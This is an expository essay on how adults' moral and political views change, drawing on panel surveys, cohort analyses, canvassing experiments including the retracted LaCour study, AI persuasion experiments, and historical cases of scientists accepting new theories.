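Kiley and Vaisey pooled three four-year GSS panels, which began in 2006, 2008 and 2010. They found no evidence of active updating on 75 of the 183 questions, about 40%. On most questions φ was between 0.5 and 0.6, so a person's answer from two years earlier predicted their current answer hardly better than their answer from four years earlier.

One of Kiley and Vaisey's examples is whether a woman who becomes pregnant through rape should be able to have a legal abortion. The estimate of φ for this question was 0.62, higher than for three quarters of the questions. Of the 2,259 people who answered it three times, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews, and 147 of them gave the new answer again in the third. If everyone's disposition were settled, about 129 would have done so. Kiley and Vaisey take the difference, 18 people or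 less than 1% of the sample, as the number of people whose views changed lastingly.

That number is probably only about half the true one. If all change were temporary, as many people would return to their first answer as would repeat the new one. Since 110 people returned, passing influences can account for about 110 of the 147 who repeated the new answer. The other 37, or 1.6% of the sample, are the lasting changers. Kiley and Vaisey use the same reasoning to estimate that lasting change affected less than 1% of people on most questions and no more than 5% on any, and those figures would roughly double too. Even so, most people who changed their answer about abortion after rape had not changed their minds for good.

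Lasting change was somewhat more common among younger people. Of the 108 questions with some evidence of updating, 22 showed a consistent difference by age, and on most of these younger people updated more. People over 30 showed no sign of updating on whether most people can be trusted or whether companies should make special efforts to promote women. But on eight of the 22, including whether ageing parents should live with their children, older people updated more. Kiley and Vaisey suggest that people may not form a clear view on such matters until they have to face them. Age made no consistent difference on the other 86 questions, which fits poorly with the idea that people's views become fixed in early adulthood.

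Changes in public behaviour, such as going to church or socialising in a bar, were also more likely to last than changes in private opinion, perhaps because other people help to keep a new habit going. Similarly, people who switched parties tended to stay with their new party, while those over 30 who called themselves more liberal or more conservative than before usually drifted back. Kiley and Vaisey infer that people change their party to match their ideology more often than the reverse.

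Confidence in the leadership of the federal executive branch had the highest φ, and nearly all of the lasting change came in the 2008–2012 panel. Barack Obama replaced George W. Bush between that panel's first and second interviews, so respondents were judging a different president and may not have changed their standards. Gay rights are the main moral exception. All six questions on the subject, including one on same-sex marriage, showed active updating. Kiley and Vaisey attribute this to the prominence of the issue at a time when political leaders were changing their positions. They add that public attention is limited, so only a few issues can change this way at once. But prominence cannot be the only cause, because some views on abortion and premarital sex also showed updating without such attention.

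Kiley and Vaisey conclude that cultural change among adults mostly follows the settled dispositions model.

### A second test of the same questions

A year later Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, repeated the comparison using structural equation modelling, which fits each model to all three answers at once. Their original test judged the models only by how well they predicted the third answer, so people who gave the same answer twice and then a different one provided little evidence. Roughly, if people have settled dispositions, an untypical answer is equally likely in any interview. If some people are updating, the first and third answers will differ more from each other than either differs from the second.

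The test covered 183 questions. Counting each one separately in every panel that included it gives 536 sets of data, which the abstract describes as more than 500 questions. Settled dispositions fitted better in 71% of these sets and active updating in 16%, and the rest were inconclusive. Settled dispositions fitted better in every panel on 69 questions. Active updating did so on only three, about reading a newspaper, having a gun at home and going to a bar. The gun question is a useful check on the method, since a gun normally stays in the house until somebody gets rid of it.

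Vaisey and Kiley regard this as even stronger evidence for settled dispositions than their earlier results. Some of the added strength probably comes from splitting the data, because a few lasting changers are harder to detect in one panel than in all three combined. They acknowledge that adding or removing a few people can reverse the result for a question, and that neither method can measure what proportion of people changed.

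An even stricter model, in which neither individual baselines nor the national average moved during the four years, fitted 83% of the data sets acceptably and 53% well. For most questions, then, there was hardly any national trend in these years for either kind of process to explain.

### How a short panel can miss slow change

In the earlier invented example, support for a reform rose by 0.6 points a year within cohorts. At that rate, a net 1.2% of adults change their minds between two interviews two years apart. That is 27 of 2,259 respondents, or 9 in a single panel of about 750. Hundreds of others give a different answer for temporary reasons or because they misheard the question. With so few people changing their minds for good, a statistical test will often find no lasting change, even though the same rate would raise support by 12 points in 20 years.

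The test can also miss change that affects everyone. If every respondent's approval of something rises by one point and stays there, the constant *a* in the equation absorbs the shift and φ may not change. Kiley and Vaisey acknowledge this limit, and also note that errors in people's answers look the same as passing influences and so push φ towards 0.5.

Their treatment of marijuana shows why these limits matter. They found that people answered consistently about whether it should be legal and that few changed their minds lastingly, and they inferred that opinion had moved mainly through cohort replacement. But measured from 1988, support for legal marijuana rose about as fast as support for same-sex marriage, roughly 1.7 points a year, which is too fast for replacement alone. Many existing adults must have come to support legalisation, but so few at a time, or so uniformly, that the panels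 detected little of the change. Vaisey and Kiley's second paper does list marijuana among the questions that showed active updating in at least one panel.

The results also depend on the years covered. Kiley and Vaisey found answers about race so inconsistent between interviews that they suggested the GSS might stop repeating its questions on racial stereotypes. Their last panel ended in 2014, the year when, according to Morgan, white Americans began to shift quickly on policies to reduce racial inequality. Adults whose views looked settled or random over one four-year period may still change in the next. Vaisey and Kiley make the same point, though they think the circumstances that cause lasting change are rare and mostly limited to major public events.

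### What longer panels add

In *Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course*, Lersch (2023) looked beyond four-year windows, using six long-running household panels from Britain, Germany, Switzerland, Australia and the United States. He examined 428 measures of attitudes, values and other elements of what sociologists call personal culture. He found strong support for the claim that people change lastingly as they move through life, in ways that depend partly on what they have already experienced. He also found a lot of fluctuation from year to year, which agrees with Kiley and Vaisey, and more varied change among people born more recently.

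Lersch attributes his conflict with earlier work partly to that work's use of short panels. But he also found that lasting changes within people are small compared with the stable differences between them. His results therefore contradict the claim that adults rarely change, but they do not imply that early life is unimportant.

In a later paper, *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, Kiley and others argue that researchers had reached opposite conclusions because they kept asking whether people change and neglected how much. They devised a measure of how much of the systematic variation in a panel comes from individuals changing and how much from differences that were already there, rather than testing the two models against each other. Across 609 questions from seven surveys in five countries, change was common but generally small. In the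 United States it was less common among college graduates than among people without a degree, which counts against the idea that education makes adults more willing to revise their views.

Small changes in this sense can still add up to large trends. Suppose that half of a country answers 2 on a ten-point question and the other half answers 8, and that over 20 years every person moves up by one point. The national average rises from 5 to 6 entirely because adults changed. But if researchers interview everybody each year, less than 1% of the variation in all the answers comes from that change, because the gap between the two halves is much wider than the one point anyone moved. Starting points are therefore more useful for predicting what a given person thinks, even though the movement explains the trend.

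### Change after 60

If dispositions settle early, the oldest adults should change least. Danigelis, Hardy and Cutler (2007), in *Population Aging, Intracohort Aging, and Sociopolitical Attitudes*, tested the stereotype that old people are inflexible or grow more conservative with age. They used GSS answers from 46,510 Americans interviewed between 1972 and 2004. The questions covered the place of women and black people in politics and the economy, civil liberties for groups such as atheists and gay people, and private matters such as sex and the right to die. They found that cohorts over 60 changed, and that more of the change was liberal than conservative, Danigelis told Live Science.

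The Wilson Quarterly (2008) reports that older Americans were still less liberal overall than those under 40, because they had started from much more conservative positions. People in both age groups had become more conservative about premarital sex and divorce. Downey's figures show that the country as a whole became far more permissive about premarital sex, mostly through generational replacement, so on this subject cohorts and the national average moved in opposite directions.

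Because Danigelis and colleagues could follow only cohorts, not individuals, deaths can distort their results, especially at these ages. Better-educated people tend to live longer and to be more tolerant, so a cohort can look more tolerant at 80 than at 65 even if no one has changed their mind. This selective survival is less likely to explain why the same cohorts became more conservative on premarital sex.

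Others have found evidence for the stereotype when they ask people to label their own politics instead of giving their views on issues. *There Are Two Americas, and Age Is the Divider* uses GSS data from 1974 to 2018 to show that Americans generally describe themselves as more conservative the older they are. Both findings can be true, because a woman of 70 may accept more than she did at 40 and still call herself more conservative if the people she compares herself with have changed even more.

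### The tortoise and the hare

In *Changeable Weather in a Cooling Climate Atop the Liberal Plateau*, James Davis, who founded the GSS, followed cohorts through 42 questions between the early 1970s and the late 1980s. Replacement pushed opinion in a liberal direction on nearly every question, by small and similar amounts each time. Changes within cohorts were often larger, but about as many were conservative as liberal, and they frequently reversed in the next period. Davis compared replacement to a tortoise and change within cohorts to a hare. Support for communists' freedom of speech, for example, fell by about 4 points within cohorts during the 1970s while replacement raised it by about 3, so the national figure hardly changed.

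Davis also checked whether some cohorts changed faster than others, since sociologists generally believed that younger people did. Only one of his 123 tests gave clear evidence of a difference. Davis measured cohort averages, so this result can be consistent with Kiley and Vaisey's finding that the young update more on some questions. Young adults could change their minds more often without moving their cohort's average any faster, if roughly as many moved one way as the other.

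Davis also found that generational replacement was becoming a weaker source of liberal change. Among Americans born before 1946, tolerance of communist speech rose by 8.8 points with each decade of birth, but among those born afterwards it fell by 4.5. On most of the other questions, later cohorts were no longer consistently more liberal than earlier ones. Davis expected changes within cohorts to increasingly determine national trends, as they later did for same-sex marriage and white attitudes to racial policy. In a separate analysis of 28 questions, he found that people who turned 16 in the 1960s were more liberal than expected from the long-term trend, which suggests that unusual times have a lasting effect on the views of people who are young in them.

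Hout (2022), in *America's Liberal Social Climate and Trends*, extended Davis's work to 283 GSS questions and the years from 1972 to 2018. After adjusting for changes in education, immigration and other population characteristics, he found that cohorts became more liberal over time on 48% of the questions and more conservative on 11%. Americans born in the 1980s and 1990s were also more liberal than those born before 1930 on 60% of the questions and more conservative on 5%. These percentages count a change of 2 points the same as a change of 30, but they do show that movement within cohorts was widespread in the population from which Kiley and Vaisey's panels came.

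The difference in time span removes most of the contradiction. A tendency too weak to detect among a few thousand people over four years can be obvious among tens of thousands over 46. Repeated cross-sections also measure only the net change in the average. Hout's results would be unsurprising even if most of the changed answers between any two interviews were noise, because averaging cancels most noise but preserves a small, steady drift.

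Abortion shows that even when people's opinions are settled, public opinion need not change through generational replacement. Kiley and Vaisey think that most people settle their views on abortion by about 18. But *Does support for the legal right to an abortion differ across generations* reports that generations hardly differ on the subject, so replacement could change overall support very little. Support still fell in the 1980s, recovered in the 1990s, dropped sharply around 2000 and then drifted up to a high point in 2022. The settled dispositions model allows for influences that temporarily push everyone away from their baselines, and these swings look like the effect of such influences. If so, a temporary influence can last for a decade, long enough to decide elections and change laws.

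### Topics that people find hard to discuss

After finding that gay rights were an exception, Vaisey looked for a way to predict how opinion on a subject changes. Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey (2024), in *Opinions on Hard-to-Discuss Topics Change More via Cohort Replacement*, proposed that the awkwardness of the subject might predict this. People may treat their views on sensitive subjects as part of who they are, and so not open to revision. They may also discuss these subjects less, and never learn that others disagree.

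They took 56 questions that the World Values Survey, an international survey that draws a new sample of people in each round, had asked between 1981 and 2020 in Argentina, Australia, Canada, Japan, Mexico, South Africa, Sweden and the United States. They recruited 802 people online in those countries to rate, from 1 to 10, how hard most of their compatriots would find it to discuss each question. Abortion, euthanasia and suicide scored high in most countries. Argentines also named corruption, and Swedes named race and immigration.

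To measure the role of replacement, Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey fitted two models to each question. One predicted a person's answer from birth cohort alone, while the other also allowed each cohort's answers to change over time. Their measure, τ (tau), is the variation explained by the first model divided by the variation explained by the second. It is close to 1 if allowing for change over time explains little more, and close to 0 if cohorts start out alike and all change together.

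More sensitive topics tended to have a higher τ in all eight countries. Each standard deviation of sensitivity went with a τ about 0.15 higher, a difference Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey do not consider large. Sensitivity did not reliably predict how much opinion changed overall, and most opinions changed little in four decades. Change within cohorts was most visible in views on child-rearing and in confidence in institutions, such as Argentines' confidence in the courts around the time of the trials of the former military rulers.

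τ can be high even when replacement caused less than half of a trend, for the same reason as in Hout's comparison of birth groups on women's roles. In the earlier invented example, where 12 of the 20 points came from change within cohorts, τ is about 0.9 if adults' ages have a standard deviation of 17 years and the interviews are spread evenly over the two decades. This helps to explain an apparent conflict over attitudes to homosexuality, which changed more than any others in most of the countries. Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey credit the change mostly to differences between cohorts, and their τ for the United States is about 0.67, but Kranjac and Wagmiller attribute more of the American change to movement within cohorts than to replacement.

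The comparison between topics is still informative, since τ has the same bias for all of them. But several of the most sensitive questions are about moral issues on which religions have firm teachings, such as abortion, euthanasia and suicide. Churchgoing in youth could create large gaps between cohorts on these questions even if nobody finds them hard to discuss.

### Change in fiction

Some of the strongest evidence for cohort succession comes from fiction, which researchers can follow over a much longer period than any survey covers. *Cohort Succession Explains Most Change in Literary Culture* (Underwood, Kiley and colleagues, 2022) analysed 10,830 works published from 1880 to 1999 to test whether an author's year of birth or a book's year of publication better explained changes in writing.

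Year of birth accounted better than year of publication for 54.7% of the variation that time explained. That is a narrow majority, and it concerns how people write, which may not change in the same way as what they think is right. Underwood and colleagues still draw a lesson that applies to moral history too. Historians usually explain a new style as a response to recent events and innovations because the record preserves these, while the early experiences that form a cohort leave few traces. Authors did change how they wrote during their careers, but the pace of change fell steeply with age.

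## Experiments in changing minds by conversation

Surveys that follow the same adults can show that their views changed, but seldom what changed them. An experiment can show the cause because researchers randomly assign people to either a persuasive conversation or a conversation about something else. With enough people, the two groups start out alike on average, so a later difference in their views must come from the persuasive conversation.

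Much of the experimental work on moral questions tests deep canvassing, in which a canvasser knocks on a voter's door, asks for the voter's opinion without criticising it, and then trades personal stories with them for about ten minutes. The study that first made the method famous was fraudulent, and it is one of the best-known frauds in recent social science.

### The retracted study

In December 2014 the journal *Science* published "When contact changes minds" by Michael LaCour, a doctoral student at the University of California, Los Angeles, and Donald Green, a political scientist at Columbia University. They reported that a conversation of about 20 minutes with a gay canvasser made voters in Los Angeles County much warmer toward gay people, and that the effect lasted more than a year. The data supposedly covered 11,948 voters, including 676 who had spoken directly with canvassers. In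 one of the two experiments, the reported gain was 6.8 points on a 0-to-100 scale of feelings toward gay people, compared with voters who had no such conversation. LaCour also claimed that more than 12% of the voters he invited joined the survey, and that nearly 90% of those answered again.

David Broockman and Joshua Kalla, then graduate students at Berkeley, admired the result and wanted to extend it. In May 2015 they launched a pilot study, but far fewer people responded than LaCour had reported. They called the survey firm they thought he had used and asked how it had gotten so many responses. The firm had never heard of the project and had never employed the person they asked for.

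Broockman, Kalla and Aronow (2015) then examined the data LaCour had posted and reported the problems in *Irregularities in LaCour (2014)*. The study used a feeling thermometer, which asks people to rate a group from 0 to 100. Answers are normally noisy, because few people know whether they feel 60 or 70 about a group. But in the second experiment, voters whom nobody had visited gave almost the same ratings in the first two surveys, with a correlation of 0.97. About 19% of them chose exactly 50 in the first survey, as real respondents often do, but only 3% did so in the next. The first ratings also matched those of a 2012 national survey so closely that a statistical test showed no significant difference. Broockman and colleagues could imitate the later surveys almost exactly by adding random noise to the national survey's answers.

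They sent their report to Green on 17 May, and two days later he asked *Science* to retract the paper. The journal did so on 28 May. In *Editorial retraction*, McNutt (2015) cites two established falsehoods: LaCour had not paid respondents as he claimed, and the paper's statement about its funding was untrue. He had also failed to produce the original survey data. LaCour did not agree to the retraction.

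### The Miami experiment

A year later, Broockman and Kalla published a genuine test of the method, *Durably reducing transphobia* (2016). They worked with the Los Angeles LGBT Center, whose canvassing LaCour had claimed to study, and a South Florida group that wanted to protect a new local law banning discrimination against transgender people.

Broockman and Kalla mailed 68,378 registered voters invitations to an online survey that didn't mention canvassing, and 1,825 people responded. Canvassers visited a randomly chosen half of them to talk about transgender people and the other half to talk about recycling, and 501 people came to the door. People who open the door to strangers may differ from people who don't, so the recycling visits allowed Broockman and Kalla to compare the two groups using only people who had opened the door. In the conversations about transgender people, which lasted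 about ten minutes, canvassers asked voters to describe a time when others had judged them for being different, and to consider whether transgender people had similar experiences.

The conversation warmed voters' feelings toward transgender people by about 10 points on a 100-point scale. Voters who had it were still more accepting three months later, in a final survey that 385 of the 501 answered. It worked for both Democrats and Republicans, and whether or not the canvasser was transgender.

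The evidence on support for the law is less clear. In the first two follow-up surveys, the conversation made no difference to it. Broockman and Kalla suspected that many voters in the recycling group did not know what "transgender" meant, so they added a definition to the question from the sixth week. The conversation group then scored 0.36 points higher than the recycling group on a seven-point scale. Broockman and Kalla had publicly registered the change before running the survey, so they could not have picked whichever wording gave the best result. But the finding depends on a wording they adopted after two surveys had found no effect, and it only just passes the usual threshold for statistical significance.

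They also showed everybody an advertisement attacking such laws. Support dropped in both groups but remained higher in the conversation group. By the three-month survey, the advertisement's effect had disappeared, but the gap between the groups was still 0.30 points.

### Three larger experiments

*Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation* (Kalla and Broockman, 2019) describes three further experiments, in which 230 canvassers reached 6,869 voters in seven places. None of the partner organisations had done this kind of canvassing before. The table compares these experiments with the one in Miami. Effects are in standard deviations because each experiment combined many questions into one scale. They are averaged over all the follow-up surveys.

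| Experiment | Voters assigned | Voters reached | What the control group discussed | Effect | Last survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transgender people, Miami doorsteps | 1,825 | 501 | Recycling | 0.16 | 3 months |
| Unauthorised immigrants, doorsteps, 2018 | 7,870 | 2,374 | A local or neutral topic, for about a minute | 0.08 | About 4.5 months |
| Transgender people, doorsteps, 2016 | 8,456 | 1,858 | Plastic bags | 0.08 | 1 month |
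| Transgender people, by telephone | 13,767 | 2,637 | An unrelated topic | 0.04 | 1 month |

These averages include people who came to the door and then ended the conversation. Among those who discussed the subject, the effects were larger, ranging from 0.22 in Miami to 0.08 by telephone. The method was still at most half as effective outside Miami. Kalla and Broockman expected this because the new groups were inexperienced, and the smaller effects are probably a better guide to what a large campaign would achieve.

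In the immigration experiment, an effect of 0.08 meant that the share of welcoming policies that the average voter strongly supported rose from 29% to 33%. The share that voters supported at all rose by 2.2 points, which narrowly missed statistical significance.

Only about 3% of voters invited to the doorstep experiments took the first survey, and canvassers then reached between a fifth and a third of those. The people who answered the last survey were somewhat older, whiter and more politically active than voters in general. Weighting the answers to correct for these differences usually made the estimated effects slightly larger, but it cannot correct for whatever makes someone willing to talk to a stranger about immigration.

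The immigration experiment also tested which part of the conversation changed voters' minds. A third group of voters had the same conversation without the stories: canvassers asked for their opinion, corrected common misconceptions and made the case for more welcoming policies. This had no detectable effect (0.02). The version with stories was about twice as long (11 minutes against 5), so the extra attention could explain part of the difference. But in the 2016 doorstep experiment, a shorter version worked about as well as the longer one. In the shorter version, canvassers only showed and discussed a video of a transgender woman's story, while in the longer one voters told their own stories.

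The video result suggests that hearing about another person's experience may be enough. Kalla and Broockman (2023) then compared several kinds of storytelling in *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice?* and concluded in favour of "perspective-getting", or hearing about the experiences of someone from the other group.

Kalla told Retraction Watch that he and Broockman had run "at least nine or 10 replications" on different issues (*10 years after the downfall of a same-sex marriage canvassing study*, 2025). That is a good record, though most of it comes from the same two researchers. They also report that door-to-door conversations about abortion did not persuade people. Minds may be harder to change on abortion because most people's views on it seem to settle early, whereas many Miami voters had hardly thought about transgender rights.

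### Conversations with AI

The experiments with AI are much larger, and they mostly test arguments. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that about 2,000 Americans who believed in a conspiracy theory became roughly 20% less confident in it after a short exchange with a chatbot that answered their specific evidence, and that the effect had not faded two months later. But whether a conspiracy happened is a question of fact, and someone can stop believing that the moon landings were faked without changing any of their moral views.

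*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) came closer to moral questions. In three experiments with 76,977 British adults, participants discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models for an average of nine minutes, while a control group had no persuasive conversation. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 before and after.

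The models moved opinion by 8.3 points when Hackenburg and colleagues told them only to be as persuasive as possible, and by 10.6 points when told to concentrate on facts and evidence. Tailoring the conversation to information about the person added less than half a point on average. Telling the models to use deep canvassing, or to recast the issue in terms of the listener's moral values, was less effective than telling them only to be persuasive.

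In one of the experiments, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, remained after a month. The initial effect was probably about 10 points, judging by GPT-4o's reported lead over a written message, so about 4 points were left.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders. Participants rated one of ten British policy positions before and after exchanging text messages with an AI system or a human persuader. The control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinion in the direction they argued for, and how much further the AI moved it.

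| Human persuaders | Effect of the humans, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| The best of 1,154 online workers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including 4 world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters chose the issues, had eight paid hours to prepare, and could win up to £1,000. The coaching let them study their own transcripts and see what the AI would have written in their place. None of the 275 people tested could be shown to be more persuasive than the AI. In a separate experiment, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to donate real money to Save the Children.

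The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

### Why stories won at the door and facts won online

In door-to-door canvassing, arguments without stories had no effect, but AI models did best when they argued from facts and worse when they imitated deep canvassing. This is partly because a chatbot cannot really do deep canvassing, since it has no personal experiences to share, such as having a friend who crossed a border illegally. Chatbots can also present far more arguments. When told to use information, one version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, which no canvasser could do in five minutes.

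The timing of the measurements probably matters too. The canvassing experiments asked for people's views days or months later, in seemingly unrelated surveys. In the AI experiments, participants gave their second rating immediately after the conversation and could easily guess what the researchers hoped to see. Some may have changed their rating to be agreeable or consistent. This should affect the human and AI persuaders about equally, so the comparison between them is sound, but all the effects may be inflated. The canvassing effects are smaller but more believable as changes of mind.

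The topics differ as well. Facts can settle how much a tax would raise, but not whether a person feels that unauthorised immigrants deserve sympathy. Most of the moral changes in the long-running surveys look more like the question about sympathy. The AI results may therefore overstate how much argument can change moral views, though nobody has shown this directly by running both methods on the same moral issue with the same follow-up.

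### What it would take for small effects to add up

*Durably reducing transphobia* invites a comparison with history. Americans' feelings toward gay men and lesbians warmed by 8.5 points between 1998 and 2012, so a ten-minute conversation that adds 10 points appears to do 14 years' work. But the 8.5 points are an average over the whole country, and the 10 points are an average over a few hundred people who answered a survey and then their doors. To change a country's opinion, a campaign has to reach the country:

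yearly change in average opinion = share of adults reached in a year × lasting effect per conversation

Between 2002 and 2018, acceptance of same-sex relations rose by about 1.3 points a year within cohorts. If a doorstep conversation permanently raises support for a policy by 2.2 points, as the immigration experiment might suggest, canvassers would have to talk to about 59% of all adults every year to produce a similar trend. In the three later experiments, each canvasser reached about 30 voters. At that rate, the United States, with roughly 260 million adults, would need about five million canvassers a year. Deep canvassing is therefore very unlikely to explain any of the national shifts. Kalla and Broockman also say that a campaign would need a very large number of conversations to produce a detectable change.

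An AI system has no such limit on reach, since hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week. If the lasting effect is 4 points, reaching a third of adults once a year would be enough to produce 1.3 points. The main uncertainty is then how long the effect lasts. Suppose a woman has one persuasive conversation a month, and each one moves her view by 10 points, of which 4 remain a month later. If those 4 points become a new starting point, as in the active updating model, her view will have moved by 48 points after a year. If her view instead keeps sliding back toward a settled baseline at the same rate, it will never be more than about 7 points above where it started when the next conversation begins. If the conversations stop, most of those 7 points will be gone within two months.

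Researchers cannot tell these cases apart with a single follow-up, for the same reason that Kiley and Vaisey needed three interviews. The 2025 AI study has only one follow-up. The immigration experiment has three, and its effect on policy views was 0.11 standard deviations after a week, 0.06 after a month and 0.08 after three to six months. These figures fit an early loss followed by a plateau, which would mean that part of the change is permanent, but the differences between them are within the margin of error. Even six months is short compared with the decades over which moral opinion changes. Adults often drift back to their earlier answers over four years, so the plateau may not last.

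Repeated conversations may also have less effect each time, because the people who are easiest to persuade change first. But the experiments measure only the people who had the conversation. If those people persuade their families, the total effect is larger than the formula's estimate.

The formula also leaves out opponents. In Miami the effects of the conversation outlasted an attack advertisement, and in 2018 the immigration effects survived a midterm campaign in which Donald Trump repeatedly warned voters about a caravan of migrants. These results are encouraging, but an advertisement is weak opposition. No experiment here sent a second canvasser to tell moving stories for the other side. Kalla and Broockman think such rival efforts might cancel each other out, though voters might still become more tolerant of people who disagree with them. Rival AI systems might also cancel each other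 out, and that may be the better outcome. Hackenburg and colleagues worry that whoever has access to the most capable system could defeat rivals who have a stronger case.

### Persuasive arguments can be wrong

None of these experiments measured whether people ended up with better views. Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 study used a politically balanced set of issues, so models argued for positions on both the left and the right. Other experiments have shown that AI can talk people into conspiracy theories as well as out of them. If a method can move people toward a view or away from it, a change of mind is no evidence about which view is correct.

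Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims that the models made in 2025, and found that the techniques that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. Each extra checkable claim was associated with a further 0.3 points of persuasion, whether or not anyone could have verified it during a nine-minute chat. A person who changes their mind after hearing 25 claims in nine minutes has not necessarily reasoned badly, because a large amount of evidence is normally a good reason to do so. But it stops being a good reason when the other side can produce evidence faster than anyone can check it.

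Deep canvassing is less open to this problem, because a canvasser can't make up a voter's own memory of being judged unfairly. Still, the canvassers knew beforehand which conclusion they wanted voters to reach, and a group campaigning for the opposite policy could also tell true and moving stories. A story about one victim of a crime committed by an immigrant can be as accurate as a story about one immigrant in need, and neither shows how common such cases are.

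## Whether science advances when scientists die

The best-known statement of the case for generational replacement is about scientists and was made by a scientist. This is surprising, because scientists argue from facts and evidence for a living, and in the AI experiments facts and evidence changed people's views more than imitations of deep canvassing did, at least for a while. Scientists ought therefore to be among the adults most willing to change their minds.

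### Planck's remark and Kuhn's use of it

The physicist Max Planck wrote in his *Scientific Autobiography* that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents "eventually die, and a new generation grows up that is familiar with ...", not because the opponents change their minds. The saying that science advances one funeral at a time is a later paraphrase.

Planck was looking back on the reception of his 1879 doctoral dissertation on the second law of thermodynamics, the law that explains why heat flows from hot objects to cold ones and never back by itself. *Water ascent in trees and lianas*, a botanical review that ends by discussing his remark, quotes his complaint that the dissertation had no effect on physicists. He believed that Hermann von Helmholtz had not read it and recalled that Gustav Kirchhoff had rejected it.

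Planck's own experience is a poor example of the lesson he drew from it, as the sociologist Peter Messeri pointed out in 1988. Physicists seem to have generally accepted his thesis not much more than ten years after he first tried to win recognition for it. Wilhelm Ostwald, a leader of the opposing school, was only five years older than Planck. Ludwig Boltzmann, whose work helped persuade physicists of Planck's view, was fourteen years older. Even Helmholtz came to recognize the importance of the ideas behind the dissertation, and wrote to the American physicist J. Willard Gibbs to acknowledge Gibbs's part in them.

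Thomas Kuhn, a historian of science, made Planck's remark famous by quoting it in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). He thought that neither side in a scientific revolution can strictly prove its case to the other, and that a scientist who has spent a career within the old paradigm, the framework of assumptions within which scientists normally work, has some reason to expect it to solve its remaining problems. He therefore did not take Planck's remark to mean that older scientists are irrational. He also thought that most scientists do accept the new paradigm, a few at a time, until the last holdouts die. *Does literature evolve one funeral at a time?* (Sobchuk and Beheim, 2025) lists Kuhn among the scholars who assumed, based on anecdotes, that Planck was right. Kuhn offered no counts, but his view was milder than Planck's, because in his account death removes only the last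 few opponents.

People use Planck's remark to support three claims that need separate evidence: that older scientists resist new theories more than younger ones do, that they resist until they die, and that eminent scientists keep rival ideas out of their fields while they live. An old professor who resisted a theory for years and then accepted it would fit only the first claim. Another might be willing to believe whatever the evidence supports, yet dominate a field so thoroughly that nobody with a different approach enters it. That field may not change until the professor is gone, even though nobody's beliefs are fixed.

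### Darwin and oxygen

The claim that resistance ends only with death is the settled dispositions model applied to scientists. If a scientific career lasts 40 years, about 2.5% of scientists leave each year, so replacement alone could raise acceptance of a theory by at most 25 percentage points in ten years.

In 1978, David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond tested Planck's claims against British scientists' acceptance of evolution after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859. By 1869 only a small minority had still not accepted it, so acceptance had spread far faster than generational replacement could have spread it. Among the scientists who had accepted evolution by then, age in 1859 was unrelated to how quickly they accepted it. But the holdouts were on average almost ten years older than those who had accepted it.

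The economists Sharon Levin, Paula Stephan and Mary Beth Walker re-examined the Darwin case in 1995. According to Hektoen International, a journal of medical humanities, they found no influence of age on acceptance in the written opinions of 78 scientists from 1859 to 1869. This is a stronger conclusion than Hull and his colleagues drew, perhaps because the two studies treated the holdouts, who were few but old, differently. Both results count against the idea that older scientists as a group held back the acceptance of Darwin's ideas.

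H. Gilman McCann studied scientific papers written between 1760 and 1795 and found that, overall, younger authors were more likely to use the chemist Antoine Lavoisier's theory that things burn by combining with oxygen. But the earliest converts, between 1772 and 1777, were middle-aged men with close ties to Lavoisier. Younger scientists became more receptive than older ones only after 1785, when most of the profession was already converting.

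McCann also noticed that British scientists were getting older on average during these decades while French scientists were getting younger. He argued that the ageing of Britain's scientific community slowed acceptance among its members of every age. If he was right, old scientists can delay a theory by leading younger colleagues to resist it too. A comparison of two countries is weak evidence for this, since national rivalry would have had the same effect, Lavoisier being French.

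### Geologists and moving continents

Geologists offer the clearest test, because their profession changed its mind completely and within living memory. The German scientist Alfred Wegener had argued that the continents drift, but by the end of the 1920s nearly all geologists had dismissed the idea. In the late 1960s they accepted plate tectonics, the theory that the earth's crust consists of large, slowly moving plates. The physicist James Trefil estimates that this change took less than five years. Replacement could have moved opinion by at most 12.5 percentage points in that time, so most of the geologists who accepted the theory must have changed their minds.

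The evidence that convinced them was mainly magnetic patterns on the ocean floor and the magnetic record in sediments and rocks. Trefil also explains that Wegener's opponents had reasons besides stubbornness to reject his theory. It lacked a mechanism for moving continents and contained false claims, such as that the average height of the continents would increase over time.

Most of the geologists who had rejected Wegener's theory in the 1920s must have retired or died by 1965, yet most earth scientists still thought that the continents stay where they are. New geologists had learned that view from their teachers, so generational replacement preserved it until new evidence appeared.

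Messeri examined the publications of 96 North American earth scientists who were doing relevant research in the 1960s and early 1970s. He identified the year in which each began to work on the assumption that the continents move, then compared the career ages of adopters and non-adopters. Those who had adopted the theory by 1963 were on average 19 years further into their careers than the non-adopters, and those who adopted it in 1964 were 23 years further. The gap narrowed from 1966, as evidence accumulated, and then reversed, with younger scientists becoming more likely to adopt the theory.

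He explained this by professional risk. While most colleagues regard a theory as absurd, a junior researcher who supports it may lose the chance of a permanent job, but a senior researcher risks less. Once the theory is respectable, supporting it carries little risk, and young scientists switch sooner because they have done less work based on the old approach. McCann's findings on oxygen fit this pattern. However, very few geologists accepted moving continents before 1966, so the early averages are based on only a few scientists. Messeri measured what scientists published, and some young geologists may have believed in moving continents before they thought it safe to say so.

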